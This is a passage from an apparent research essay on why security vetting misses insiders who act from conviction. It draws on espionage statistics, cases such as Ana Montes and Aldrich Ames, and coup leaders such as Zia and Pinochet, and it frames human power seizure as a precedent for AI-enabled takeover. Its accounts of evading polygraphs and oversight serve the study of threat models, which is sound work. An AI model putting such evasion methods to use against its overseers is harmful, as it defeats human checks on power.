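3. The person shows *concerning behaviours*, meaning visible conduct that colleagues could treat as a warning, such as breaking workplace rules.
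4. The organisation fails to notice, ignores the problem, or imposes a punishment that adds to the stress.
5. The person prepares and carries out the act, often leaving technical traces that could have alerted the employer.

A final event may lead the person to spy. Herbig gives the example of someone going through a divorce who resists the idea of spying until one more lawyer's bill arrives. Other circumstances can reduce the risk, so a person may move toward spying but never do it.

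This sequence plausibly describes many known cases, and it gives managers several chances to help before harm is done. It also assumes that the intention usually forms after hiring, as the work Schouten cites suggests.

The model fits a contented, disciplined person much less well. He may have none of the resentments in the first step, and the third step consists largely of failures of self-control. The second step fits him only because it fits nearly everyone, since Shaw's list of stressors includes marriage, graduation and promotion as well as misfortunes. For someone who wants power, a promotion may matter because it gives him an opportunity, without causing any distress.

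Shaw and colleagues built a scale for judging risk from employees' messages. One of its components measures how closely a person's history and characteristics resemble those of earlier offenders. If earlier offenders were mostly indebted or aggrieved, such a scale would give a low score to a new kind of offender.

Someone who acts from conviction may still have a trigger, but PERSEREC's categories probably wouldn't cover it. The triggers in the 2017 study are separation or divorce, a financial crisis, a threat to oneself or one's family, and conflict at work or in private life. None of them covers a war, an election or a government policy that the person considers intolerable. One intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba told the court that she "felt morally obligated" to help the island defend itself against US policy. Her grievance was about the treatment of other people, so a supervisor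 checking for divorce, debt or quarrels in the office would have had no reason to ask about it.

Herbig found that people with divided loyalties often spoke of helping a country or cause and played down the harm to the United States. People can justify their actions this way without being angry at an employer or leading disordered lives. Only the last step still applies to such a person, because even a calm and happy insider has to do something to misuse his access.

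### People who act alone

Grievance was much more common among spies who worked alone. In the 2002 data, disgruntlement was a motive for 33 of the 86 lone spies (38%), but for only nine of the 64 who worked in pairs or groups (14%). Divided loyalties, the motive closest to conviction, were equally common in both, at 22%.

Selection may similarly explain Borum's finding that mental illness is no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. A terrorist organisation has good reason to turn away unstable recruits, who might talk or make mistakes. People who act alone go through no such selection, so a low overall rate would be compatible with a higher rate among them.

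An insider who used AI systems in place of accomplices could fall on either side of this division. He would have no fellow conspirators to reject him for being erratic. But if he were a senior executive or official, employers would have repeatedly selected him for composure and competence as he rose. Many of the lone spies in PERSEREC's data were junior servicemen, who had gone through far less of that selection.

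### Who is missing from the data

PERSEREC's reports cover only spies whom the authorities identified and whose names became public. As Wood and Wiskoff pointed out, nobody can tell from such sources how many others the authorities caught but chose not to prosecute, or never caught. The Carter administration began to prosecute espionage aggressively in 1977, which may account for some of the later increase in known cases.

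Spies who show the usual warning signs may be more likely to get caught. A spy who suddenly buys an expensive car gives colleagues something to report, while a frugal spy who acts from conviction doesn't. If warning signs do make detection more likely, known spies will show more of them than undetected spies.

The 2002 report contains a hint of this. The authorities intercepted 39 of the 150 spies before they could pass on anything. They intercepted only two of the 33 people with divided loyalties (6%), against 32% of everyone else. Conviction may not be the reason, since many of the intercepted spies were inept young servicemen looking for money, whereas foreign intelligence services had recruited a third of the divided-loyalties group and presumably guided them. Still, people who acted from conviction were less likely to be intercepted, which makes it more plausible that others like them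 were never found.

Vetting distorts the sample in the opposite direction. It turns away some applicants because of debt, drink or drugs, and any of them who would have become spies never enter the database. The more effectively vetting screens out people in debt, the fewer indebted spies the database will contain, and the less useful a check on debt will appear.

An invented example shows how much the two effects can mislead. Suppose that 100 applicants would misuse their access if hired, and that half of them are in debt. Vetting rejects 30 of the 50 indebted applicants and none of the others, so the employer hires 20 who are in debt and 50 who aren't. If investigators catch 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, they will catch 12 indebted offenders and ten others. A researcher studying those 22 would report that 55% of offenders had debts, although the share was 50% among the applicants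 and 29% among the people hired.

Nobody knows the real rates, so PERSEREC's percentages can't be corrected in this way. Vetting also affects only the people who go through it. Of the 173 spies in Herbig's 2008 report, 126 are known to have held clearances. Some of the others stole what they passed on or got it from people with access. Their debts and habits may help explain why they became spies, but reveal little about the kind of person a clearance investigation or a reliability programme would miss.

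## How did insiders acting from conviction pass vetting?

Individual cases can supply some of what PERSEREC's totals leave out, such as what investigators asked, what they learned and what they did about it. Of the six people below, five acted at least partly from conviction. The sixth, Aldrich Ames, spied for money. The questions for each case are what officials checked, what they found, what they had no means of finding, and what finally exposed the person. Cases this famous can't show how often vetting fails, because histories don't cover the applicants whom investigators turned away.

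### Ana Montes

Montes, the analyst who told the court that she had felt morally obligated to help Cuba, worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, from 1985 until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. She passed information to Cuba throughout. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005) covers her four background investigations and a polygraph. Officials blacked out much of the text before releasing it, but most of the account of her vetting is legible.

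The FBI carried out the first investigation in March 1980, soon after Montes joined the Justice Department as a typist. People who knew her described her as loyal, very moral and extremely independent, and she qualified for Top Secret access. That decision was probably right, because Montes became angry about US policy in Latin America only later, as a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University. The US invasion of Grenada in 1983 hardened her views. A fellow student who was secretly working for Cuba noticed her anger, and in December 1984 Montes had dinner in New York with a Cuban intelligence officer and agreed at once to help. The following March she travelled secretly to Cuba.

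So investigators had something to find when Montes applied to DIA in June 1985. Her lawyer later told prosecutors that the Cubans had steered her towards the agency and helped with the application, though she always denied it. DIA interviewed her and collected references, which were excellent. Unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency, it did not give applicants a polygraph or a psychological test, and Montes knew she would not face a polygraph. DIA was short of analysts for the wars in Central America. In February 1986 it gave her access to its most sensitive intelligence under a waiver, four months before her background investigation was complete.

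The investigation of Montes raised two real concerns. The first was falsification, probably about her master's degree, which she had claimed on her application but which Johns Hopkins did not award until 1988. The second was loyalty, because around the time she changed jobs an official had suggested that her opposition to US policy on Nicaragua made her disloyal. When an investigator asked her about this, she replied that a citizen had every right to criticise the government, and that she had never advocated its overthrow or belonged to a subversive group.

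Those answers may well have been true, and they covered most of an allegiance check. The investigator could learn very little from her opinions, since most of the students and professors around her at Johns Hopkins also thought US support for Nicaragua's Contra rebels was unjust. DIA's security staff did ask the personnel office and the lawyers whether to dismiss her while she was still on probation. Officials couldn't agree whether this was a security or personnel matter, nobody took formal action, and she kept her access.

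The interview did teach Montes to be much more careful about voicing her opinions at work, she said after her arrest. Before then, colleagues could have heard roughly what she thought.

### Later checks on Montes

DIA reinvestigated its staff every five years. In Montes's 1991 reinvestigation, five colleagues and supervisors spoke well of her, and she volunteered that she had lied when she joined. She had told DIA that she once used something in 1979 (evidently a drug, though its name is hidden in the released text), but she had actually used it in 1982, while working for the Justice Department. Two days later she called to admit something else, about her student days in Spain. An official reviewing the case noted her tendency to "twist the truth" but thought that a six-year-old deception would not justify action against her. Confessing may have helped her, since someone who admits a small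 lie can seem more honest about everything else.

The next year Montes used the Privacy Act, which lets Americans see government records about themselves, to request her own security file. DIA released the investigative material to her. She photographed the reports and gave the pictures to the Cubans.

By 1994 she had also passed a polygraph. The test was limited to counterintelligence, and the rules let examiners ask fairly directly whether she had ever engaged in espionage, given classified material to an unauthorised person, or had unauthorised contact with representatives of a foreign government. She could not have answered truthfully and passed, so vague wording does not explain why the test missed her. The account of how she passed is redacted from the released text, but the Department of Defense Inspector General recommended that examiners learn to spot countermeasures, the tricks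 people use to distort their readings. Nobody could study her charts later, because the rules at the time required polygraph offices to destroy them.

The Inspector General also wanted DIA to start giving applicants polygraphs. In support, the review cites four other spies, Pollard, Souther, Hall and Pelton, who reportedly would not have applied for a job that required one. That is better evidence of deterrence than the National Research Council had in 2003, though it seems to rest on what people said or inferred afterwards. A polygraph requirement in 1985 might have kept Montes away too. But she was evidently less afraid of the test by September 2000, when she applied for a fellowship at the National Intelligence Council, a senior analytical body, that required her to pass another polygraph.

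The most promising warning came from a colleague in April 1996. That February, Cuba had shot down aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, an exile group. The day before the shootdown, Montes had arranged for US officials to meet members of a think tank's delegation that had just visited Cuba. The day after it, a representative of the think tank told the press that the United States shared the blame. The colleague suspected that Cuba, with Montes's help, had planned the whole sequence to sway American opinion. He knew that she opposed US policy, and he had heard second-hand that she took a phone call while working on the crisis at the Pentagon, became agitated and left early.

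Seven months later a DIA investigator interviewed Montes. She relaxed when she realised he was asking only about the shootdown, and other officials confirmed her account of the meeting. Each of the colleague's points had an innocent explanation. The colleague had also worried about her attending academic groups on Cuba, but one of her supervisors thought hearing different views made her a better analyst. The investigator could not substantiate the allegation.

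DIA was carrying out her second reinvestigation during the same months. It finished the reinvestigation in March 1997, noted no concerns, and admitted her to another secret programme in May.

### What the checks on Montes could not see

Montes's supervisor certified her on an annual form that covered problems such as drinking, debt, trouble with the police, and emotional difficulties, and he reported none. She lived alone in a modest flat. She told interrogators that she would have refused a salary from Cuba, and the Inspector General found no credible evidence that she was paid anything close to what Ames received. At work she earned rapid promotions, top appraisals and one of the highest awards in US intelligence.

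She also took no classified documents home. She memorised what she read, wrote it down later, and searched the agency's computers only for subjects she could justify as part of her job. A bag search would have found nothing, and her computer searches looked like an analyst's normal work.

The FBI was already looking for an unidentified Cuban agent inside US intelligence. By April 1998 it was trying to trace a trip the agent had made to the US base at Guantánamo. It first assumed the agent probably worked for the CIA. Some of the travel records it needed no longer existed, because the military routinely destroyed them after six months. Meanwhile, DIA had a two-year-old file on a Cuba specialist whom a colleague suspected.

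Most of the explanation of how the search led to Montes, headed "Serendipity", is withheld from the released text, but DIA was briefing Pentagon officials about her by November 2000. When FBI agents confronted her in September 2001, they told her that a senior Cuban intelligence official had supplied information implicating her. The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that agencies' reluctance to share information had let her continue spying for years. A Pentagon counterintelligence official said that "we only really catch the dumb spies" and that catching Montes had been luck.

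### Manuel Rocha

Rocha worked for Cuba for even longer and reached a higher rank. He served in the State Department from 1981 to 2002. According to *Justice Department Accuses Former U.S. Ambassador of Being a Cuban Spy* (Benjamin, 2023), he spent a year on the National Security Council staff with responsibility for Cuba and was ambassador to Bolivia. He then advised the US military's Southern Command for about six years.

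Cuban intelligence seems to have recruited Rocha before he applied to the State Department. ClearanceJobs' *Former U.S. Ambassador Accused of 40 Year Espionage for Cuba* (2023) places the recruitment in Chile in the early 1970s and reports that he applied under Cuban direction. The University of Navarra's *Embajador de EEUU y espía para Cuba* (2024) dates his secret work only from 1981. If the earlier date is right, Rocha was already disloyal when he applied, unlike the people in Schouten's more common pattern, who turn after they are hired. The first investigation would then have had a real chance to find him.

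Much less is public about Rocha's vetting than about Montes's. A diplomat with his access would have gone through an initial investigation and several later ones, and he kept his access throughout. According to the University of Navarra, he aroused no suspicion in four decades. If anyone did report him, nothing came of it while he was in government.

Checks on foreign ties would probably have pointed investigators to the wrong country. Rocha was born in Colombia, so they had good reason to ask about relatives and property there, but his commitment was to Cuba, through contacts he had made elsewhere. His apparent politics would have misled them too. He later said he had built up a right-wing image as cover, so an investigator looking for sympathy with Cuba would have met people who thought he opposed it.

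Rocha exposed himself by talking about his past work to an undercover FBI agent, who posed as a representative of Cuban intelligence and met him several times. He had left the State Department about twenty years earlier. The FBI must have suspected him before it sent the agent, so the meetings gave it evidence but were not how it first heard of him. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge gave him the maximum sentence of 15 years, according to the Justice Department. The department later sued to revoke his US citizenship.

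### Nathan Laatsch

DIA hired Laatsch in August 2019, when he was in his early twenties, and he became a data scientist and computer specialist in its Insider Threat Division, according to Good Morning America's *Intelligence agency IT specialist charged with attempting to provide classified information*. That division exists to find employees like Montes. Laatsch held a Top Secret clearance and had access to some of the most restricted programmes, according to JNS's *Former US Defense Intelligence staffer pleads guilty*.

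In March 2025 Laatsch emailed a friendly foreign government, which court records do not name, and offered it classified information. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that the email denounced the Trump administration. The FBI learned of the offer that month, and an undercover agent took over the correspondence. Laatsch copied secret material at his desk, left a thumb drive in a park in Virginia and later carried out notes hidden in his clothes. FBI agents arrested him on 29 May.

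His motives were mixed. Gokmen (2026), in *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*, reports that he asked for citizenship of the other country and said that he was "not opposed to other compensation", although he didn't need material compensation. Someone who wants to leave a country because he detests its government may want citizenship elsewhere as much for political reasons as for selfish ones. But citizenship is still a personal benefit, and Montes asked for nothing comparable.

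No flaw in his original vetting has become public, and it is hard to see what a better investigation in 2019 could have found. The administration he objected to took office in January 2025. At most, an investigator might have asked how he would respond to a government that appalled him, and even a sincere answer at 22 would have been a poor guide to what he would do. A reinvestigation early in 2025 would have had a few weeks to detect the change.

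The FBI caught Laatsch within three months but took more than sixteen years to catch Montes. Laatsch had to find a recipient himself, which he did by email, whereas the Cubans had approached Montes through a friend. Laatsch pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 to transmitting national defence information and faces a maximum of life in prison. The court is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027.

### Rodney Wilkinson at Koeberg

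In December 1982, explosions damaged the Koeberg nuclear power plant near Cape Town. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) identifies the bomber as Rodney Wilkinson, a white South African fencing champion working with the African National Congress (ANC), then fighting apartheid. He had put explosives directly on the steel head of a reactor's pressure vessel. Because the plant had not begun operating, the reactor had built up no radioactive inventory, so he could do great damage to the project without causing a nuclear accident.

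Wilkinson had worked at the site before, taken plans of it to the ANC, and then returned to another job there. His second hiring is the relevant one, because by then he was an agent with a target. Bunn and Sagan don't describe how the plant vetted him. A construction site employs many temporary staff, and a white national sportsman presumably looked like a safe choice to officials who expected the ANC's saboteurs to be black. A thorough check might have turned up his politics or his contacts abroad. A test for drink, debt or mental illness would have been irrelevant, whatever it showed, because the plan depended on his agreement with the ANC.

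He left before the bombs went off and escaped on a bicycle. No security check exposed him. The detailed account of the attack comes from interviews he later gave to the journalist David Beresford.

In their main text, Bunn and Sagan present the bombing as the most spectacular example of sabotage by disgruntled workers, and suggest that it was probably meant to send a message to management. The ANC connection, which they give in a footnote, fits the facts better. Wilkinson's quarrel was with the South African state, so good treatment by his managers would not have protected the plant. If specialists can classify a political saboteur as a disgruntled worker, data on insiders' motives may understate conviction in other cases as well.

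### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering laboratory in 1972. The laboratory did research for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. Urenco uses gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. The same process can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

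By most accounts, the Dutch security service investigated Khan and cleared him for limited work. He had studied in Europe for years, had a European wife and seemed likely to stay. His foreign nationality was no secret, so investigators would have known which foreign ties to check. But they could not have foreseen in 1972 how he would react when India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Within months of the test, he had written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help build a bomb.

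That autumn Khan's employer sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo to help translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge, work his clearance did not properly cover. A colleague, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious of the centrifuge drawings he saw at Khan's home and of Khan's requests for photographs. Veerman warned his superiors, without effect. In 1975 the laboratory moved Khan away from centrifuge work after he asked too many questions. He left for Pakistan that December and did not come back. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court threw out the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

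Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the Dutch had wanted to arrest Khan but the CIA had asked them to let him go so it could watch him. If so, the last failure, letting Khan go, was a deliberate risk unrelated to vetting.

Khan is the only one of the six who clearly combined nationalism with ambition on a large scale. In Pakistan he ran the enrichment laboratory, which the government later named after him, and cultivated a reputation as the father of the bomb. He went on to supply centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His later career doesn't show that he was already this ambitious as an engineer in 1974, and he may not have known himself how much he wanted to serve his country and how much he wanted to be the man who saved it. Nothing in his behaviour in Amsterdam resembled the decline that a reliability programme looks for. Colleagues found him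 friendly and hard-working, and his helpfulness was part of how he got to see the drawings.

### Aldrich Ames

Ames showed nearly every warning sign that screening is supposed to catch. A CIA officer, he sold the names of the agency's Soviet sources to Moscow from 1985 and received up to $2.5 million over nine years. His colleagues knew he drank heavily. In 1989 he paid about half a million dollars in cash for a house, and he drove a Jaguar to work. He told people his wife's family in Colombia was rich. A colleague who knew the family doubted this and reported his new wealth, also in 1989, but the inquiry moved slowly and lost momentum.

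Bunn and Sagan cite Ames, who passed polygraphs while he was spying, to show that even continuing checks can miss an insider. Investigators eventually matched large deposits in his bank accounts to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

The evidence that convicted Ames was the kind that financial checks look for. If the CIA had examined his accounts properly in 1989, it would probably have stopped him about four years earlier. Montes had a mortgage and was careful with money, so the same examination of her accounts would have found nothing suspicious.

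### The person or the process?

Process failures helped Montes as well as Ames, so her profile doesn't fully explain why she went undetected. DIA let her start sensitive work before it had finished checking her. It caught her in a falsehood and did nothing, partly because two offices couldn't agree on which of them was responsible for dealing with her. After a colleague accused her, DIA's investigator took seven months to interview her, and several agencies held back information that would have shortened the search.

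Had DIA enforced its own rules in 1986, it might well have dismissed her within a year of her arrival. That would have been luck, because the offence would have been lying on an application, which some honest employees also do. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of spies and 10% of other applicants make such a false statement. Finding one would then raise the odds that an applicant is a spy from 1:999 to only 1:333. An agency can reasonably insist on honest applications for other reasons, and doing so will occasionally remove a spy, but it won't teach the agency how to recognise one.

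The colleague's report in 1996 was different because it concerned Cuba and was correct. Even so, a better investigation might not have exposed Montes. The investigator had a coincidence of dates, some political opinions and a second-hand story about a phone call, and the people he asked supported her. He would have needed surveillance to learn much more, and few agencies would put an award-winning analyst under surveillance on those grounds. DIA's investigators also heard of a remark about Montes by someone on loan from DIA to the FBI, and attributed it to personal dislike. They may have been right about the dislike, and an agency that acted on every such remark would spend most of its time investigating people who were merely unpopular.

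Poorly executed vetting can miss even people who state their convictions openly. Nidal Hasan, the army psychiatrist who carried out the Fort Hood shooting, had defended suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden to colleagues and supervisors for years. Bunn and Sagan explain that removing him would have been slow and troublesome, that the army needed psychiatrists, and that his evaluations were positive despite very poor work. Detailed notes on his behaviour stayed in local files, which the army destroyed when he moved on. Better procedures could have stopped Hasan because he told people what he believed, but they would have done much less against Rocha, who professed the opposite of his real beliefs.

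Sometimes officials identify a risk and a leader overrules them. After Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, sent troops against Sikh separatists at the Golden Temple in June 1984, her officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused because she held that a secular leader could not exclude one community from her house. Two of the Sikh guards, one a longtime personal favourite, killed her that October. The officials were reacting to an event that could change loyalties, as India's test changed Khan's plans. But their proposal treated every Sikh guard as a suspect, though most presumably intended no harm.

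A better-run process would almost certainly have stopped Ames and could have stopped Khan, whose employer gave him documents beyond his clearance and ignored a witness. It would have had a fair chance of stopping Montes, mainly for incidental reasons. No missed warning has become public for Rocha or Laatsch, and too little is known about the checks on Wilkinson to judge. This is roughly what one would expect if both the person's profile and the process matter, since even a well-run process can find less when a person shows fewer signs.

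Each pass also made an insider harder to suspect later. DIA treated Montes's clean results as evidence that she was trustworthy and gave her more access because of them, though she would have passed whether or not she was spying.

### Signs that were clear only in hindsight

On the day of her arrest, Montes had a quotation from Shakespeare's *Henry V* on display in her cubicle, about a king who knows what his enemies intend "by interception which they dream not of". She later explained that it referred to her double life, but before the arrest anyone who passed her desk could take it as a suitable joke for an intelligence analyst. Her aloofness, her habit of leaving office birthday parties early and her wish to work on Cuba also seemed significant only once her spying was known. In the damage assessment, specialists who already knew what she had done described an immature personality bent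 on retaliating against authority. Her acquaintances had described her in 1980 as a compassionate woman with a flawless reputation.

Other signs were visible at the time. DIA knew of Montes's false statements, her opinions and her colleague's suspicions. Veerman saw the drawings in Khan's house, and Ames's colleagues could see his car. Rocha's years in Chile became significant only once the FBI knew about his recruitment, since many future diplomats had lived in Latin America. Wilkinson's return to a former employer looked like an ordinary job application. For Laatsch, no sign has come to light except the email that exposed him.

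| Person | What officials checked and found | What they could not have found | What exposed the person | Clear only in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montes | Four background investigations, a polygraph and an inquiry; false statements, criticism of US policy, one colleague's suspicion | In 1980, a recruitment four years away; later, large payments or documents at home | FBI search for an unknown Cuban agent | Quotation at her desk, aloofness, wish to work on Cuba |
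| Rocha | Clearance checks over a long career; no adverse finding made public | Open sympathy for Cuba, which he hid behind right-wing views | Undercover FBI agent, decades later | Time in Chile |
| Laatsch | Top Secret clearance; no adverse finding made public | In 2019, his anger at a government elected in 2024 | His own emailed offer | Nothing known |
| Wilkinson | Checks at Koeberg unclear; the plant hired him twice | Impairment that explained the plan | The bombing, then his own interviews | Return to a former employer |
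| Khan | Limited Dutch clearance; foreign nationality known, colleague's warning ignored | In 1972, his reaction to India's 1974 test | Suspicious questions at work, then his departure for Pakistan | Eagerness to help with translations |
| Ames | Reinvestigation and polygraphs; drinking and sudden wealth known | Very little | Bank deposits that matched his meetings with a Soviet diplomat | Very little |

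## Do people who seize power from inside look unreliable beforehand?

Several of the best-known coup leaders got their commands because they seemed obedient, devout or uninterested in politics. Others aroused suspicion for years and kept their careers anyway. Coup leaders are a closer precedent than spies for someone who might use advanced AI to take over a state, because they use authority they already hold instead of copying secrets for somebody else. Until the last day, most of what a coup leader does is part of his job.

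Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, distinguishes two kinds of coup in Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a *military coup*, officers order troops to seize important buildings and then declare a new government. In an *executive coup*, a lawful head of state removes the checks on his power, for instance by packing the courts, until the old legal order no longer binds him.

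### Which plotters succeed

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 477 attempted military coups between 1950 and 2017 and examines whether their leaders already belonged to the political elite, as defence ministers, service chiefs or members of a ruling junta. The numbers of successes below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Leaders of the attempt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
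|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in the political elite | 191 | about 146 | 76% |
| Other officers, mostly middle and lower ranks | 286 | about 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

The elite officers made two in five of the attempts but nearly two-thirds of the successful ones. Officers count as elite because of their political position, which doesn't always match their rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser, a colonel, was an outsider when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952. By 1954 he sat on the ruling junta, so his move that year against General Naguib counts as an elite coup.

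Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, had earlier sorted coups strictly by rank in his book *Seizing Power*. His top group is generals, his middle group is majors to colonels, who command the fighting units, and his bottom group is captains and below. Albrecht and colleagues report that he found 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. The middle and lower ranks made 197 of the attempts. Singh's main result, as Orbach (2017) summarises it in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, is that coups are more likely to succeed when their ringleaders hold higher rank.

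Singh explains this by treating a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers don't want a civil war and don't want to end up on the losing side, so each backs whichever side he expects the others to back. The plotters therefore have to make their victory look inevitable. They might capture the radio station and announce the army supports them. A senior general might call the commanders together, tell them everyone has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. A chief of staff can do this much more easily than a captain.

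Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they joined. If that is typical, an army full of people who sincerely support the constitution can still go along with a coup, and vetting the lower ranks for loyalty protects a state less than one would hope. Orbach doubts that it is. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers had begun to lean towards the rebels when the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. No important figure could then support the rebels, because they all accepted the emperor's authority as divine.

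The link between rank and success has other possible explanations. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, points out that senior officers may control more force. They may also be better at judging when to act, in which case their success rate partly reflects their caution.

If any of these explanations is right, someone who intends to seize power would benefit from waiting for promotion and behaving in whatever way his superiors reward.

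### Zia-ul-Haq

Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to whom A. Q. Khan had offered his services, chose Zia to command Pakistan's army in 1976. Zia overthrew him in July 1977, and Zia's government hanged him in 1979.

Bhutto made the judgement himself. Zia was the most junior of eight lieutenant generals in contention, and the outgoing army chief, Tikka Khan, had recommended two others. According to Criterion Quarterly, most of the advice Bhutto received was against Zia. Bhutto later claimed that the head of Pakistan's main intelligence service had recommended Zia, but nobody has confirmed this. According to Dawn, Bhutto's reasons for choosing Zia are still not completely clear.

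Much of Bhutto's evidence for Zia's loyalty seems to have been flattery. Zia once came to Bhutto's lodgings to say he had personally checked the security arrangements. After Zia left, Bhutto reportedly told his wife that he had found the next army chief. Zia also proposed making Bhutto colonel-in-chief of the Armoured Corps, as The Friday Times' *Bhutto And Zia At Kharian* describes, and had Bhutto's own tailor sew the uniform as a surprise. On another occasion, Zia swore loyalty with a Quran in his hand.

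Bhutto also thought Zia had no following. Zia's family were refugees from East Punjab, not from the districts and clans that supplied most of the army. He was pious and humble in manner, and he did not look much like a soldier. The Los Angeles Times' *Career Soldier Zia Became One of Asia's Canniest Political Leaders* reports that his apparent lack of political ambition was said to have made him attractive.

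The army's records gave a different picture. In 1970 Zia was deputy head of a Pakistani training mission in Jordan. When civil war broke out there, he took command of a Jordanian armoured division, although the mission had no authority to fight. His superior recommended a court martial, but a powerful friend persuaded Pakistan's president to spare him. A few years later another superior, General Shariff, recorded in Zia's annual report that he bypassed the chain of command, and army headquarters took Shariff's side. (An earlier bad report, from his first regiment, probably reflected only that a religious young man didn't fit in with anglicised cavalry officers.)

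Both of the later complaints concerned Zia's willingness to exceed his authority, a highly relevant warning sign. Bhutto knew what Zia had done in Jordan, but took it as proof that Zia would do anything for the ruler he served.

Bhutto had even tested Zia. In 1973 the army uncovered a plot against the government, and Zia presided over the court martial. He briefed Bhutto on it daily, often without going through Tikka Khan, and gave the plotters the heaviest sentences that the other members of the court would accept. This won him Bhutto's trust, and in 1977 he overthrew Bhutto in a coup.

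Criterion Quarterly treats Zia's humility as a mask for ruthless ambition, but its writer already knew about the coup. An insecure officer who wanted only a good career might have flattered Bhutto just as much. Zia seized power after a disputed election and months of protest, when another army chief might have done the same, and nothing in the account shows that he was considering a coup in 1976.

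The flattery could still have counted against him. Suppose, for illustration, that two of the eight generals would have seized power given the chance, and that such men make elaborate displays of loyalty 60% of the time, while the others do so 20% of the time. A display then triples the odds that a general would seize power, from 1:3 to 1:1. A ruler who promoted the most demonstrative candidate would do worse than one who drew lots. The effect would probably grow as officers learned that he rewards such displays.

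### Pinochet and Sisi

General Carlos Prats, who commanded Chile's army and firmly opposed military interference in politics, resigned on 23 August 1973 after losing the support of his generals. On his recommendation, President Salvador Allende replaced him with his deputy, Augusto Pinochet. Prats had worked closely with Pinochet and knew him as a dutiful officer with no obvious politics. He had also seen Pinochet help put down a revolt by a tank regiment that June. Nineteen days after his appointment, Pinochet led the coup in which Allende died. That morning, Allende couldn't reach Pinochet and reportedly worried that the plotters had arrested him.

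Some evidence suggested that Pinochet was disloyal, but Allende didn't have it. According to a US intelligence report from September 1972, declassified decades later, Pinochet said in private that Allende would have to step down or be eliminated. By most accounts, though, navy and air force officers did much of the planning, and Pinochet committed himself only about two days before the coup. He later claimed to have planned it for much longer, but he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. If he did join late, he could have told Prats truthfully in August that he had made no plans.

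Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood won Egypt's presidency in 2012. That August he retired the country's most senior generals and made Abdel Fattah al-Sisi defence minister. Sisi had run military intelligence, had dealt with the Brotherhood for the army and had a reputation for piety. Some of the Brotherhood's opponents suspected him of secretly belonging to it. On 3 July 2013, after huge protests against Morsi, Sisi removed him from office. Sisi became president the following year.

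Sisi's public record suggested loyalty to the army above all. In 2011 he defended soldiers who carried out "virginity tests" on women detained at a protest. Bhutto took Zia's piety as a sign that he had no political ambitions, and Morsi seems to have taken Sisi's piety as a sign that Sisi shared his political ambitions.

Albrecht and colleagues classify Morsi's removal as a coup in which senior officers act to stop political reforms that would reduce the military's influence. An officer with that motive may consider himself entirely loyal, because he is protecting the institution he has served all his life.

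It is hard to establish afterwards when such people decided to act. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), another podcast interview, Singh says he talked to coup makers for around six hours each and then to people who knew them. Some explained very convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic. He then learned that they had been plotting, or at least considering, a coup years earlier, when the situation was quite different. He couldn't tell whether they had been insincere or their reasons had changed along the way. A security interviewer has less time than Singh did and talks to people who still have a lot to lose by being frank.

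### Hugo Chávez

Chávez's superiors repeatedly suspected him. In December 1982, when he was a young captain in the Venezuelan army, he and a few fellow officers swore an oath and founded a secret movement to change the country's political system. He taught at the military academy for part of the 1980s and recruited cadets there.

By most accounts, rumours of Hugo Chávez's political activity reached his superiors by the mid-1980s, and they posted him to a remote town near the Colombian border. In December 1989 the army detained him and several other majors on suspicion of planning to kill President Carlos Andrés Pérez. Investigators could not prove it, and the army released the majors and scattered them among posts without troops. General Carlos Julio Peñaloza, who commanded the army until 1991, later said that he had warned Pérez about the conspiracy.

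None of this ended Chávez's career. He studied for a master's degree in politics, and the army promoted him to lieutenant colonel and in 1991 gave him command of a parachute battalion at Maracay, near the capital. On 4 February 1992 he used the battalion in an attempted coup. A captain had revealed the plot to his superiors the day before, which gave the government some warning but did not prevent the attempt.

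The army correctly suspected Chávez more than two years before he acted. Because it lacked proof, it eventually let him return to a normal career, as most employers would. It could have kept him in posts without troops indefinitely, with little harm to anyone but him. That would have required a rule that suspicion too weak to justify punishment can still justify keeping someone away from a combat unit. The American reliability programmes have a rule like this, since officials resolve doubts against the individual. But the Venezuelan army also contained officers who sympathised with Chávez, and they might not have applied such a rule to him.

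The coup failed in Caracas, where the plotters did not capture Pérez. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* reports Singh's view that the attempt had widespread support but that the plotters garbled their message. Chávez surrendered and went to prison.

### Failures inside the Soviet system

The Soviet Union put more effort into guaranteeing loyalty than any of these governments did. Its warships carried political officers, whose job was to teach the crew Communist doctrine and watch their morale and opinions.

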